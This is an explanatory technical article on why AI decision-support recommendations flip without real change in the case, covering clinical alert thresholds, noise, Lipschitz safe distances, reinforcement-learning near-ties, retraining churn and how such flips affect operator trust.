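# Unstable recommendations in AI decision support: causes, measurement, effects on operator trust, and remedies

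## What is an unstable recommendation?

AI decision support is software that advises a person, who then decides what to do. Its recommendations are unstable when they change even though nothing that matters in the case has changed. Suppose a hospital system scores each patient's risk of sudden deterioration from 0 to 1 every five minutes, and recommends that the nurse call the rapid response team when the score reaches 0.50. A patient scores 0.49 at 10:00, 0.51 at 10:05 and 0.49 at 10:10, so the system recommends no call, then a call, then no call. The patient's condition was the same throughout, and the score rose only because a blood-pressure cuff read slightly low once.

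The patient is invented, but this kind of monitoring is common. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, describe its use at Stanford Hospital, where the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial score used at hundreds of hospitals, combines 31 clinical measures into a new value between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 65.0, the system automatically alerts the patient's nurse and physician. The hospital in *Continuous monitoring in COVID-19 care* computed a simpler score every five minutes from heart rate and breathing rate alone. Other systems have no fixed schedule. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested a score that updates whenever staff record a new observation. The median stay in their prospective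 test included 74 observations, each of which could change the advice.

Whether a score falls just above or just below an alert threshold can matter a good deal. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score was just below the threshold of 65.0 with patients whose highest score was just above it. They reasoned that measurement noise puts such patients on one side or the other almost at random. For patients at the threshold, they estimated that the alert and the team discussion it triggered reduced the rate of emergencies (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the interval includes zero when the comparison extends to patients more than nine points from the threshold. But nearly one patient in ten had a highest score within seven points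 of the threshold, and if the estimate is roughly right, a little noise in the score changed what happened to some of them.

### From score to action

The nurse in the example is the operator, the person who receives the recommendation and decides whether to act on it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes the operator mainly as a safety checkpoint who makes the final decision after the system has gathered and interpreted the information. The recommendation is the discrete action the system proposes ("call the team"), not the numerical score behind it (0.51).

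A system can turn the one into the other with a threshold. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, write the rule as follows, where *f*(*x*) is the model's risk score for a patient with data *x* and *τ* is the threshold:

*d* = 1 if *f*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, and *d* = 0 otherwise.

Here *d* = 1 means "act". The rule uses only which side of the threshold the score falls on. A large change in the score, such as from 0.51 to 0.95, can therefore leave the recommendation unchanged, while a small one, such as from 0.49 to 0.51, can reverse it. Some systems have more than one threshold. Churpek and colleagues evaluated theirs at 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk.

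Where there are many possible actions, a system can instead score each one and recommend the action with the highest score. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes a human dispatcher who checks a power grid every five minutes and receives a proposed remedy for overloaded lines, such as changing the connections at a substation or the output of a generator. The AI has learned a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action. The hospital's threshold is also a policy, with only two actions. The grid system's recommendation can change even if the leading action's score does not fall, because another action's score can rise above it. The margin is the distance between the best score and the second best, or between a score and its threshold, and a small margin makes a reversal easy.

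A flip is a change from one recommended action to another. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the recommendation differs between two versions of the same case. The person measuring it chooses what to compare, and that choice affects how to read the result. Miller and Blume train a model many times, then calculate the share of all possible pairs of trained models that disagree about a single patient. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs. If 90 models recommend an action and 10 do not, 900 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 0.18. An even split produces 2,500 disagreeing pairs and a rate of about 0.51, which is the maximum. Tjhay and colleagues instead measure the share of steps at which the AI's action on disturbed data differs from its action on clean data, and this rate can reach 1. A flip rate of about one half is therefore the worst possible result under the first method but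 a middling one under the second.

### Four sources of change

Two versions of a case can differ because the input differs slightly, a new reading has come in, or someone has retrained the model or run the same model twice on the same input.

In the first case, the patient, the moment and the model stay the same but the input changes, perhaps because the cuff reads low or a laboratory value fails to arrive. A perturbation is a small change to the input that should not alter the right action. Tjhay and colleagues wrote software that deliberately perturbs the data from a simulated power grid. At random moments, it selects one measurement of generation, load or power flow. One time in five it replaces the value with zero, as if a sensor had failed, and otherwise it multiplies the value by a random factor. The disturbance lasts six steps on average, or half an hour of grid time. It changes only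 the data the AI receives, not the actual state of the grid. This is the cleanest of the four cases to study because the experimenter knows that the disturbance itself gave no reason to change the advice.

The nurse mostly deals with new readings over time, which are harder to interpret. The patient may really have changed in the five minutes between readings, so a change in the score can reflect the patient's condition, noise, or both. *SepsisAI*, a system for intensive care, scores patients hourly for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with a threshold of 0.5. The developers' paper, *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, shows risk profiles of patients without sepsis whose scores crossed the threshold in isolated readings.

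Retraining a model can also change its advice when the patient's chart stays the same. After the hospital installs a new version, the model's estimate may move from 0.49 to 0.51. Miller and Blume retrained several types of model 100 times each. In one set of runs, they held the training data fixed and varied only the random elements of training, such as the starting values. With 5,000 simulated training cases, every type of model had an average accuracy between 74.0% and 74.1%, but the neural networks' risk estimates for individuals varied much more between runs than those from logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Churn is the share of cases on which two successive versions of a model disagree.

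The last case is the repeated query, in which nothing differs. A logistic regression such as the Epic index always returns the same score from the same 31 inputs, but a language model can answer one question in two ways because it usually chooses its words partly at random. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats this as a matter of consistency, meaning whether the same task produces the same outcome over several runs. It separates consistency from robustness, meaning how performance holds up under rewording, changes of format or mild shifts in conditions. The distinction is useful because a language model with the randomness switched off may give the same reply whenever a question is repeated and still reverse its advice when a nurse phrases the question differently.

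It helps to identify the source of the instability before trying to fix it. Averaging the last hour of scores, for instance, would reduce fluctuations on the nurse's screen but would not address instability caused by a change of model.

### Flips, warranted changes and errors

A warranted change is a flip justified by a real change in the case or by better information about it. If the patient's breathing had quickened and blood pressure had fallen by 10:05, the system should have changed its advice, and keeping the old advice would have been dangerous. A blood test result that arrives at 10:04 can also warrant a change, even if the patient's condition is the same, because it gives the system more information. A flip with neither justification is unwarranted.

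The line between warranted and unwarranted flips is not always sharp. When a measurement is missing, the eCARTv5 score that Churpek and colleagues developed uses the most recent earlier value, except that it treats blood gases and lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, as missing after 24 hours. A patient's score can thus change on the second day only because an old lactate result has expired. A flip at that point looks unwarranted, because the patient is no different and the system has less information. But these values change quickly, and clinicians tend to order them only for patients who are already deteriorating. A day-old result may mislead more than it informs, so one could reasonably argue that dropping it improves the system's information. Deciding whether the flip is warranted therefore requires a medical judgement as well as the definition.

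A recommendation is an error if it differs from the right action, whereas a flip is a difference between two recommendations. If the case has not changed and only one action is right, two different recommendations cannot both be correct, so every unwarranted flip contains at least one error. (Near the threshold the error may do little harm, since calling and waiting are about equally sensible for a patient whose true risk is almost exactly 0.50.) Many errors, however, involve no flip. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a widely available sepsis score on 31,951 hospitalizations, with an alert threshold of 25 out of 100. Judging each hospitalization by its highest relevant score gave about six false alerts for every true one, and judging the predictions one by one as the stay went on gave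 about 24. These ratios don't measure stability, because a patient who never develops sepsis and whose score stays at 30 for two days generates false alerts the whole time without a single flip.

Stability and correctness can therefore occur in any combination. The table uses a hypothetical patient who needs the response team throughout one hour, during which the system produces twelve readings.

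| | Right on average | Wrong on average |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Recommends the call at all 12 readings | Recommends no call at all 12 readings |
| **Unstable** | Recommends the call at 8 readings, no call at 4 | Recommends the call at 4 readings, no call at 8 |

The system in the upper right cell is the misleading one, because its twelve identical recommendations look conclusive. The system in the lower left cell is more annoying to use but better, because most of its advice is correct, though the nurse has trouble telling which.

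A measure of stability alone does not distinguish the table's columns. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes running a task repeatedly and scoring its consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A system that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If each reading in the table counts as a run, both stable cells score 1 and both unstable cells score about 0.11. An evaluation also needs a measure of stability because average accuracy does not measure it. Miller and Blume's models have nearly equal accuracy but differ greatly in how steady they are for an individual patient.

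### Trust and reliance

The nurse's response involves both trust and reliance, which people often don't distinguish in everyday speech. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the operator does with the advice. The grid dispatcher whom Tjhay and colleagues describe has the usual options of accepting the recommendation, asking for more information or an explanation, or looking for a different action.

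Lee and See identify three grounds for trust in automation: performance (what it does), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it). They place predictability under performance, along with reliability and ability. An unwarranted flip damages trust in performance most directly, since the nurse who read "no call" at 10:00 had good reason to expect the same advice at 10:05. It may also damage trust in the process, because people infer how a mechanism works from how it behaves, and a nurse who sees the advice reverse may decide that the algorithm is reacting to noise.

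Predictability is still a poor guide to whether a system deserves trust. The stable but wrong system in the table is predictable, yet Lee and See would call the nurse's confidence in it overtrust, meaning trust that exceeds what the automation can do. They also note that operators can come to trust a system with a constant fault once they have found a way to work around it. Steady errors therefore have some advantage over erratic ones, but only if the operator knows they are errors.

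Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. In the scheme that Lee and See adopt, beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action. Workload, the effort of using the system, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill also affect the intention, and lack of time can stop a person from acting on it. A nurse who thinks poorly of the scoring system may still call the team every time it recommends a call, because a needless call does much less harm than a missed emergency. A colleague who thinks highly of it may leave the 10:05 recommendation unanswered because another patient has just fallen. *Trust Us* summarises part of this process by saying that people weigh trust, as an attitude, against perceived risk, and that the result is the intention to rely. The sceptical nurse needs little trust to follow the advice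 because doing so carries little risk.

People's reports about themselves can contradict their behavior. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids' help. A trust questionnaire and a log of which recommendations the operator followed therefore measure different things, and a run of flips could lower the questionnaire score without changing how often the operator follows recommendations.

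## Why can a small input change reverse a recommendation?

Suppose a hospital's system recommends calling the response team for a patient whose systolic blood pressure is 80, but not for the same patient at 120, with every other reading the same. The recommendation must change somewhere between 80 and 120, and testing the midpoint, 100, narrows the range. If the system recommends a call at 100, the change lies between 100 and 120. If it does not, the change lies between 80 and 100. Each test halves the interval, and its two ends still receive different recommendations. After twenty tests the ends are less than 0.0001 millimetres of mercury apart, so a difference that small is enough to reverse the recommendation.

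This argument does not depend on how the system works. It holds for a neural network, a printed table of rules, or a nurse who always judges the same readings in the same way. All it needs is an input that can vary continuously and two values of that input that lead to different advice. The places where the advice changes form a boundary, and only a system that gives every patient the same advice has none. A third option, such as "check again in ten minutes", gives the system two boundaries instead of one, although crossing either of them may matter less. (Text does not vary continuously, but a change of wording can reverse a language model's advice too.)

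A device that passes smoothly from one decision to the other cannot always decide in time. *Buridan's Principle* (2016) explains why with the example of a donkey between two equally attractive piles of hay. If the donkey's later position depends continuously on where it starts, then from some starting positions it reaches neither pile before it starves. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, show rigorously that a device that behaves continuously and has to pick one of several options will take arbitrarily long over some inputs. A system that must advise the nurse every five minutes cannot take that long. Once a sensor has turned the blood pressure into a stored number, the software compares numbers in a fixed time, so the advice arrives on schedule but changes abruptly at the boundary.

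Designers can still influence how many cases fall near the boundary. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision support before hospitals use it, measures this as the share of patients whose score lies within a chosen distance of the threshold. The Stanford figure, nearly one in ten patients close to the alert threshold, is an example. The share depends heavily on the application. In *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), a further stage of information moved about 2% of patients across the threshold in a diabetes dataset, but 10% to 12% in a heart disease dataset. The new information warranted those changes, so they do not measure instability. They suggest, however, that noise of a given size would cause more flips in the heart disease dataset, because more of its patients are close to the boundary.

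### The safe distance

How close is too close? The answer depends on the margin and on how steeply the score responds to its inputs. The Lipschitz constant, *L*, is the largest change in a score per unit of change in the input. If an input moves by a distance *δ*, the score therefore moves by at most *Lδ*. With a single threshold, a flip requires the score to cross the whole margin *m*, which it cannot do while *Lδ* is smaller than *m*. The advice is therefore safe as long as

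*δ* < *m* / *L*.

When two actions compete, both scores can move. The leading score may fall by *Lδ* while the runner-up rises by *Lδ*, so the gap *g* between them can close by 2*Lδ*. The advice is then safe as long as

*δ* < *g* / (2*L*).

Suppose "call" leads "wait" by 0.04 and each score has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The safe distance is 0.04 / (2 × 2) = 0.01. Engineers often normalise inputs by rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1, which makes 0.01 equal to 1% of the range. If systolic pressure ranges from 50 to 250 millimetres of mercury, that is 2 millimetres. The recommendation therefore cannot reverse if the cuff reads 1 millimetre low, but it might if the cuff reads 5 millimetres low.

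Published versions of the formula differ slightly, depending on how they measure the size of a change. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives *g* / (2*L*) when size is measured by the single input that moved most. If size is instead measured by straight-line distance, and *L* limits the movement of all the scores taken together, the 2 becomes √2. The leader's fall and the runner-up's rise then share one limit, so they cannot both reach it. In the example, this extends the safe distance from 0.01 to about 0.014.

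*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that these are the largest distances that can be guaranteed from the gap and *L* alone, because for some scoring functions the gap closes at exactly that point. A change beyond the safe distance can flip a recommendation but doesn't have to. A particular patient's recommendation may withstand a much larger change than the formula indicates, because *L* is the steepest slope anywhere in the range of inputs and the score may be nearly flat around that patient's readings.

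The formula also shows why a large gap is weak evidence of stability. A system with a gap of 0.40 and a constant of 100 has a safe distance of only 0.002, one fifth that of the system above, even though its gap is ten times as large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of neural networks with a built-in limit on *L*, similarly notes that a standard network can have a much larger gap than a limited one and lose it over a much smaller distance. The units of the score are also arbitrary. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the gap and *L* by ten, so the safe distance stays the same. A nurse who sees one option far ahead on the screen therefore cannot tell from that lead how large an error in the readings would reverse the advice.

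### What makes a score steep

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer can magnify differences that the previous one produced. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the whole network can magnify it at most 2¹⁰ (1,024) times. Most changes are magnified far less because the layers do not all magnify the same difference. But training a network only for accuracy does nothing to keep this limit low, and methods that lower it have drawbacks.

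The number of inputs also matters. If a score adds up 31 normalised inputs, each with a weight of 0.05, an error of 0.01 in one input changes the score by only 0.0005. If all 31 inputs are wrong by 0.01 and every error pushes the score the same way, the score changes by 0.0155, enough to raise a patient's score from 0.49 to above 0.50. Ordinary noise rarely does this, because independent errors mostly cancel. With errors of about that size, the typical change is nearer 0.003. But an attacker can deliberately make the errors push the same way. In their power-grid simulation, Tjhay and colleagues shifted many readings at once, each by up to 10%, in the direction that lowered the score of the AI's preferred action. A worst-case safe distance is therefore the right figure for a system that someone may attack, but it is pessimistic for a system subject only to ordinary measurement errors, such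 as those from a loose cuff.

Some scores have no finite *L* because they change in steps. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, might split patients by whether they breathe more than 20 times a minute. Its score can jump when a patient's breathing rate crosses that threshold, however small the change. Averaging hundreds of trees, as many commercial models do, makes the steps smaller but doesn't remove them.

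Scores that sort readings into bins behave in the same way. One of the most widely used is the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which is a points system, not a learned model. NHS England requires ambulance services and acute hospitals to use it, according to the systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. The scoring table reproduced in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* assigns no points for 12 to 20 breaths a minute and two for 21 to 24. A patient breathing room air might have an oxygen saturation of 95% (one point), a systolic pressure of 98 (two points) and otherwise normal signs. The total would be 3 at 20 breaths a minute and 5 at 21. According to *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, current guidelines recommend a medical escalation at 5, so one extra breath a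 minute reverses the advice. A nurse who counts for half a minute and doubles the result will record 20 or 22 depending on whether she counts the last breath.

Bins also have a stabilising effect. Between 12 and 20 breaths a minute, the score does not change with breathing rate, so small errors in the middle of that range cannot flip the recommendation. Binning concentrates the instability at the edges of the bins, so it is worthwhile only if few patients have readings there. Some hospitals also let senior ward nurses decide not to escalate a high score when, for instance, a treatment plan is already in place.

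Missing data can reverse a model's recommendation even when *L* is low. When a sensor fails, some systems enter a default value, such as the zeros in the power-grid simulation. If the true reading was 0.60 on the normalised scale, entering zero changes the input by 0.60, sixty times the safe distance in the example above. Using the last known value or a typical value instead usually keeps the change smaller.

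### How often laboratory noise crosses a threshold

The safe distance shows which flips are impossible, but estimating how many occur requires realistic noise and real scores. Pescatore, Milliken and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Validation of a Serum Biomarker Signature*, made this estimate for a blood test that combines five proteins into one score and compares it with a cutoff to detect early pancreatic cancer. The laboratory first measured four of the proteins repeatedly to see how much the results varied (the fifth already had an approved commercial test). For each of 738 patient samples, the researchers then simulated 1,000 repeat measurements, shifting every protein level at random in proportion to its known variation, and recalculated the score each time.

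For 695 of the samples, or about 94%, the result was the same in all 1,000 simulations. Another 26 crossed the cutoff at least once but kept their original result at least 80% of the time. The remaining 17, or 2.3%, kept it less than 80% of the time, so repeating the test on the same blood would have had a more than 20% chance of reversing the result. The uncertain samples were those with scores near the cutoff, as the formula predicts.

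These figures are reassuring for a single test, but they come from employees of the company that developed it, and the simulation covers only laboratory variation, not day-to-day changes in a person's protein levels. The team also tested the effect of a systematic error. When they raised one protein's reading by 28.8%, the largest distortion they had seen from certain antibodies in the blood, 9 of the 738 samples moved from negative to positive. Repeating the measurement would not expose this kind of error if the antibodies were still present.

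A monitoring system takes repeated readings, so its recommendation has many more chances to flip than one based on a single blood test. Suppose noise puts a patient's score on the wrong side of the threshold in one reading out of ten. With a reading every five minutes and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong recommendation within an hour is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. In practice, errors are often not independent, since a badly fitted cuff can affect many readings in a row. Wrong recommendations would then come in fewer but longer spells.

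### Why learned policies have so many near-ties

Frequent decisions cause a further problem for policies learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards which actions work best. Many such policies rely on an estimate for each action, usually written *Q*, of the total future reward from taking that action for one interval and the best actions from then on. Since *Q* is calculated as if the best actions will follow, a slightly wrong drug dose that the system can correct in five minutes has little effect on the total, and the *Q* values of the right and wrong doses are almost the same.

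Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, worked this out for a simple control problem and argued that it holds for typical control systems. One can write the relation as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + *A*(*s*, *a*) · Δ*t*,

where *V*(*s*) is the value of situation *s* if every action is the best one, Δ*t* is the interval between decisions, and *A*(*s*, *a*), the advantage, is how much action *a* falls short of the best action per unit of time. *V* is the same for every action, so it has no influence on which one ranks first. Only the last term does, and it shrinks with the interval. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved under general smoothness conditions that the differences between actions are of the order of Δ*t*. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the smallest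 difference between any two actions the action gap, and gives the same rate of shrinkage.

Suppose the second-best treatment yields 0.12 fewer units of value per hour than the best, each learned *Q* value can be off by up to 0.02, and *L* is 2.

| | Decision every 60 minutes | Decision every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| True gap between best and second best | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Safe distance, *g* / (2*L*) | 0.03 | 0.0025 |
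| Largest combined error in the two estimates | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Can the errors reverse the ranking? | No | Yes |
| Decisions per day | 24 | 288 |

The gap and the safe distance are both twelve times smaller at five minutes. If the policy's estimates were perfect, the shorter safe distance would hardly matter. Shortening the interval shrinks the gap, but it also shrinks how much the gap varies between patients, so the boundary between the two treatments stays roughly where it was. The formula overstates the danger in this case because most of *L* comes from *V*, which rises and falls for both treatments together. The instability comes from estimation errors, which need not shrink with the interval. Tallec and colleagues point out that once the error is much larger than the gap, the estimated ranking is likely to be wrong. Because a network's errors differ from one input to the next, a slight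 change in a reading can put a different action first.

Baird's simulations show how hard it is to learn such small differences. His controller had to bring a single number to zero with the lowest penalty. With a time step of 0.01, Q-learning, the standard method of estimating *Q* values, needed 1,003 steps to find approximately the right policy. With a time step of 0.0001, it needed 96,764. A method that estimated the advantages directly needed 216 steps in both cases, which suggests that the difficulty came from calculating a tiny difference between two large numbers, not from the control problem itself. Tallec and colleagues found a similar pattern with modern neural networks on several simulated robots. A standard method performed worse or more erratically as the time step shrank, although in one task the results were too noisy to draw a conclusion.

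The gap between the values of two actions does not always shrink with the time step. The proof by Tallec and colleagues assumes that the value of a situation changes smoothly, and they give a counterexample in which a motor has to swing a pendulum upright. From some positions the motor can push the pendulum straight up, but from positions right beside them it must first swing it back and forth to gain speed. At the border between the two, a brief push in the wrong direction makes an extra swing necessary, however short the time step. A patient about to lose the last chance of a treatment is in a similar position. Near-ties are common when a later action can repair an earlier one, but the gap may stay large when it cannot.

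The evidence is mixed on whether this matters at the intervals hospitals use. Most research on learned treatment policies for sepsis has used four-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compares policies trained at steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays, with 25 possible combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. It cites earlier work in which changing to one-hour steps significantly altered the learned policy. In its own comparison, however, the one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall. On hourly test data they scored 95.8 and 96.3, on a scale where 100 means that every patient survives, against 93.3 for the eight-hour policy and 94.1 for the clinicians. The confidence intervals overlap, and the scores are estimates from past records, since no patient received the policies'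 advice.

This is some evidence against simply making decisions less often. A policy that acts every eight hours misses changes in the patient that an hourly policy can respond to, and in this experiment that seems to have outweighed any harm from smaller gaps. But one hour is twelve times as long as five minutes, and Sun and Tang did not measure the gaps or count how often noise changed the recommended dose. The stability they report is how reliably a policy's value can be estimated from the records, so an hourly policy could score well on it and still alternate between two doses.

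### Are near-ties harmless?

In a single decision between two almost equally good actions, it matters little which one the system recommends, as long as the scores are accurate and changing course does no harm. Choosing the second-best action loses no more than the difference between the two scores. In the five-minute example that difference is 0.01, which a nurse could reasonably ignore.

The loss grows when switching carries a penalty. Suppose each change of treatment loses 0.05, for the nurse's time and the disturbance to the patient. Advice that alternates at every five-minute reading produces eleven switches in an hour, which lose 0.55 in total. Staying with the worse treatment for the whole hour loses only 0.12, less than a quarter as much, even though each alternating recommendation was nearly optimal on its own. The *Q* values do not reflect this difference unless the designers included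 the switching penalty in the rewards and the current treatment in the model's input.

A reversal can cause further problems when an action takes several steps. A grid dispatcher may have two good ways to relieve an overloaded line, each requiring two switching operations. If the recommendation flips after the first operation, the dispatcher may end up with the first half of one plan and the second half of the other, and that combination could overload a different line. The system compared only the two complete plans, which were nearly tied, and not the mixture of them.

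A small input change can also reverse a recommendation when one action is clearly better than the other. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that a threshold of one half makes sense if the two possible errors are equally harmful and the prediction model is correctly specified. If a missed emergency does nine times as much harm as a needless call, however, calling and waiting are equally good at a risk of 0.10. At a risk of 0.50, waiting has an expected harm of 4.5 (half of nine) and calling has an expected harm of 0.5 (half of one). A system with its threshold at 0.50 still changes its recommendation between 0.49 and 0.51, although patients at both scores clearly need the call, so each flip to "no call" is a serious mistake. An inaccurate model can have the same effect even with a well-chosen threshold, since a patient who scores 0.10 may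 really have a risk of 0.40.

The Stanford comparison directly tests whether alerting and not alerting are about equally good for patients with borderline scores. If they were, patients just above the alert threshold should have fared about the same as those just below it, but those just above appear to have had fewer emergencies. The comparison does not count the staff time that alerts take up. Unless alerts take up a great deal of it, though, the two options were probably not about equally good for patients near the threshold.

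## Why does retraining change the advice on an unchanged case?

A patient near the threshold can also get different advice because the hospital has replaced the model with a version retrained on newer records. This isn't necessarily rare even when both versions are equally accurate, because two models can have the same average accuracy while making their mistakes on different patients.

### Many models fit the same records

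Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its scores match the outcomes of past patients as well as possible. Often, many different settings match them equally well. Suppose that patients in a hospital's records who breathe fast also have fast heart rates, so that the two readings, once normalised, are nearly always equal. If *b* is the breathing rate and *h* the heart rate, the scores

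0.2 + 0.6*b*  and  0.2 + 0.6*h*

fit those records equally well. Then a patient arrives with *b* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.3, perhaps because she takes a drug that slows the heart. The breathing formula gives her 0.68 and the heart-rate formula gives her 0.38, so with a threshold of 0.50 one recommends a call and the other does not. If such patients are rare, a test of average accuracy will hardly distinguish the two formulas.

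For simple models, a fixed rule can determine which of the candidate formulas is used. Developers commonly add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which in this example favours splitting the weight evenly between the two readings. A standard solver then finds the same formula every time it runs on the same records.

Neural networks usually have many weights, and many settings of those weights work about equally well. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them after each small batch of records, taken in random order. The final weights depend partly on the starting weights and the order of the records. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs with different seeds can produce different networks that perform equally well. Chance also affects which records are available, since a hospital that had started collecting data a month later would have recorded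 different patients.

### A hundred versions of one model

To see how much these accidents matter for an individual, Miller and Blume trained 100 versions of each model and tested them all on the same 10,000 cases. In some runs every version had a new sample of training cases, and in others only the seed changed. The training sets had 500 or 5,000 cases. Each case was a simulated patient with five readings, three of which affected the outcome. The models ranged from a logistic regression with 6 parameters to a neural network with 33,841, far more than the number of training cases.

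Their prediction interval width is the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's 100 risk estimates. If that range runs from 0.35 to 0.60, the width is 0.25. They also calculate each patient's flip rate over all 4,950 pairs of versions. If 30 versions would treat a patient and 70 would not, 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs disagree, and the flip rate is 0.42. In general, if a share *p* of the versions recommends treatment, the flip rate is close to

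2*p*(1 − *p*) = ½ − 2(*p* − ½)².

The subtracted term is zero only when *p* is ½, so an even split gives the highest flip rate. This rate is the chance that the patient's advice changes when the hospital swaps one randomly chosen version for another.

The table gives results for simulated patients whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5, just under the treatment threshold of about 0.53. Each cell shows the average interval width followed by the average flip rate.

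| Training cases | What varied | Logistic regression, standard solver | Logistic regression, random training | Larger neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Training sample | 0.260 / 0.304 | 0.240 / 0.275 | 0.491 / 0.398 |
| 500 | Seed only | 0 / 0 | 0.083 / 0.059 | 0.137 / 0.062 |
| 5,000 | Training sample | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.114 / 0.130 | 0.154 / 0.155 |
| 5,000 | Seed only | 0 / 0 | 0.105 / 0.101 | 0.093 / 0.069 |

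With 500 training cases, the network's estimates for one of these patients typically spanned almost half of the scale from 0 to 1, depending on which cases were in the training set. A patient would have a flip rate of 0.398 if 27 of the 100 versions disagreed with the other 73. Yet the models' average accuracy at this training size ranged only from 72.4% to 73.8%.

For the patients in the table, changing only the seed produced 28% of the network's sampling width with 500 training cases and 60% with 5,000. These results support a weaker claim than Miller and Blume's conclusion that the seed alone can cause as much variation as a new training sample. The seed's share grew mainly because the sampling effect shrank with more data. Flips caused by the seed did not decrease, going from 0.062 to 0.069, so a hospital cannot count on a larger database to remove them.

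The instability also depends on the training method, not only on the size of the network. Logistic regression has a single best solution for a given set of records, and the standard solver found it every time. Fitting logistic regression with the random, batch-by-batch method used for networks made its estimates vary with the seed too, and with 5,000 cases its advice flipped more often than the larger network's. Training presumably stopped at slightly different points around the best solution.

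Flips were concentrated near the threshold. With 5,000 training cases, patients whose true risk was below 0.3 or above 0.7 had a flip rate of 0.000 under every model. With 500 cases, flips also occurred farther from the threshold. The predicted risk for one patient, whose true risk was 0.381, fell above or below the threshold depending only on the network's seed.

The researchers repeated the experiment on real patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments, using models that predict death within 30 days. Logistic regression and a neural network both had an accuracy of about 93%, and they were nearly equal on a stricter measure of how well the probabilities fit. Accuracy alone reveals little here because only 7% of patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would also score 93%. The network's estimates again varied more than the regression's, but much of the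 variation was among high-risk patients, whose estimates were well above the treatment threshold of 0.07. A change from 0.30 to 0.45 may reduce a doctor's confidence in the estimate, but it does not change the recommendation.

Miller and Blume therefore recommend the simpler model when accuracy is similar. This is sensible advice for their data, but their simulation favours simpler models because it used a logistic regression to generate the outcomes. Where the true relationship between readings and risk is more complicated, a simple model may be more stable but less accurate.

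### Churn from one version to the next

A hospital sees only two of the possible versions of a model, the old one and its replacement. Churn is the share of cases on which those two disagree, whereas the flip rate is the share of version pairs that disagree on a given patient. The flip rate averaged over all patients therefore equals the churn averaged over all pairs of versions.

Accuracy sets only loose limits on churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an old model that is right in 90% of cases and a new one that is right in 91%. Churn is lowest, at 1%, if the new model gets everything right that the old one did and corrects another 1% of cases. It is highest, at 19%, if the two models never make a mistake on the same case, because the old model's errors (10%) and the new model's (9%) then all produce disagreements.

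When there are only two possible actions, every disagreement between the old and new models is either a correction or a new mistake. In this example, accuracy rises by one percentage point, so corrections must exceed new mistakes by one point. At a churn of 1%, every change is a correction. At 5%, the update corrects 3% of cases and gets wrong 2% that were previously right. At 19%, those figures are 10% and 9%. A hospital told only that accuracy rose by one point cannot tell which of these updates it has installed.

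The evidence on whether the affected patients can be identified in advance is encouraging. For each of three datasets, about income, credit and mortgages, Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained a collection of models on the same data with different random choices and kept those that performed about equally well. They marked a case as ambiguous if any two of these models disagreed about it. Then they simulated updates and checked whether the cases that flipped were ones they had already marked. A small update increased the training data from 95% of the records to all of them, and a large update doubled it.

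With standard neural networks, the small update changed the prediction for 0.7% to 2.9% of cases, and the large one for 4.2% to 5.8%. The ambiguous cases made up only 2.1% to 5.3% of each test set but included 73% to 85% of the cases that flipped after a small update and 47% to 68% of those that flipped after a large one. Marking 5% of cases at random would catch only about 5% of the flips. A hospital could use the method to list patients whose advice is likely to depend on the next update, but it would have to train many models, and after a big change in the data the list might miss about half of the patients whose advice changes.

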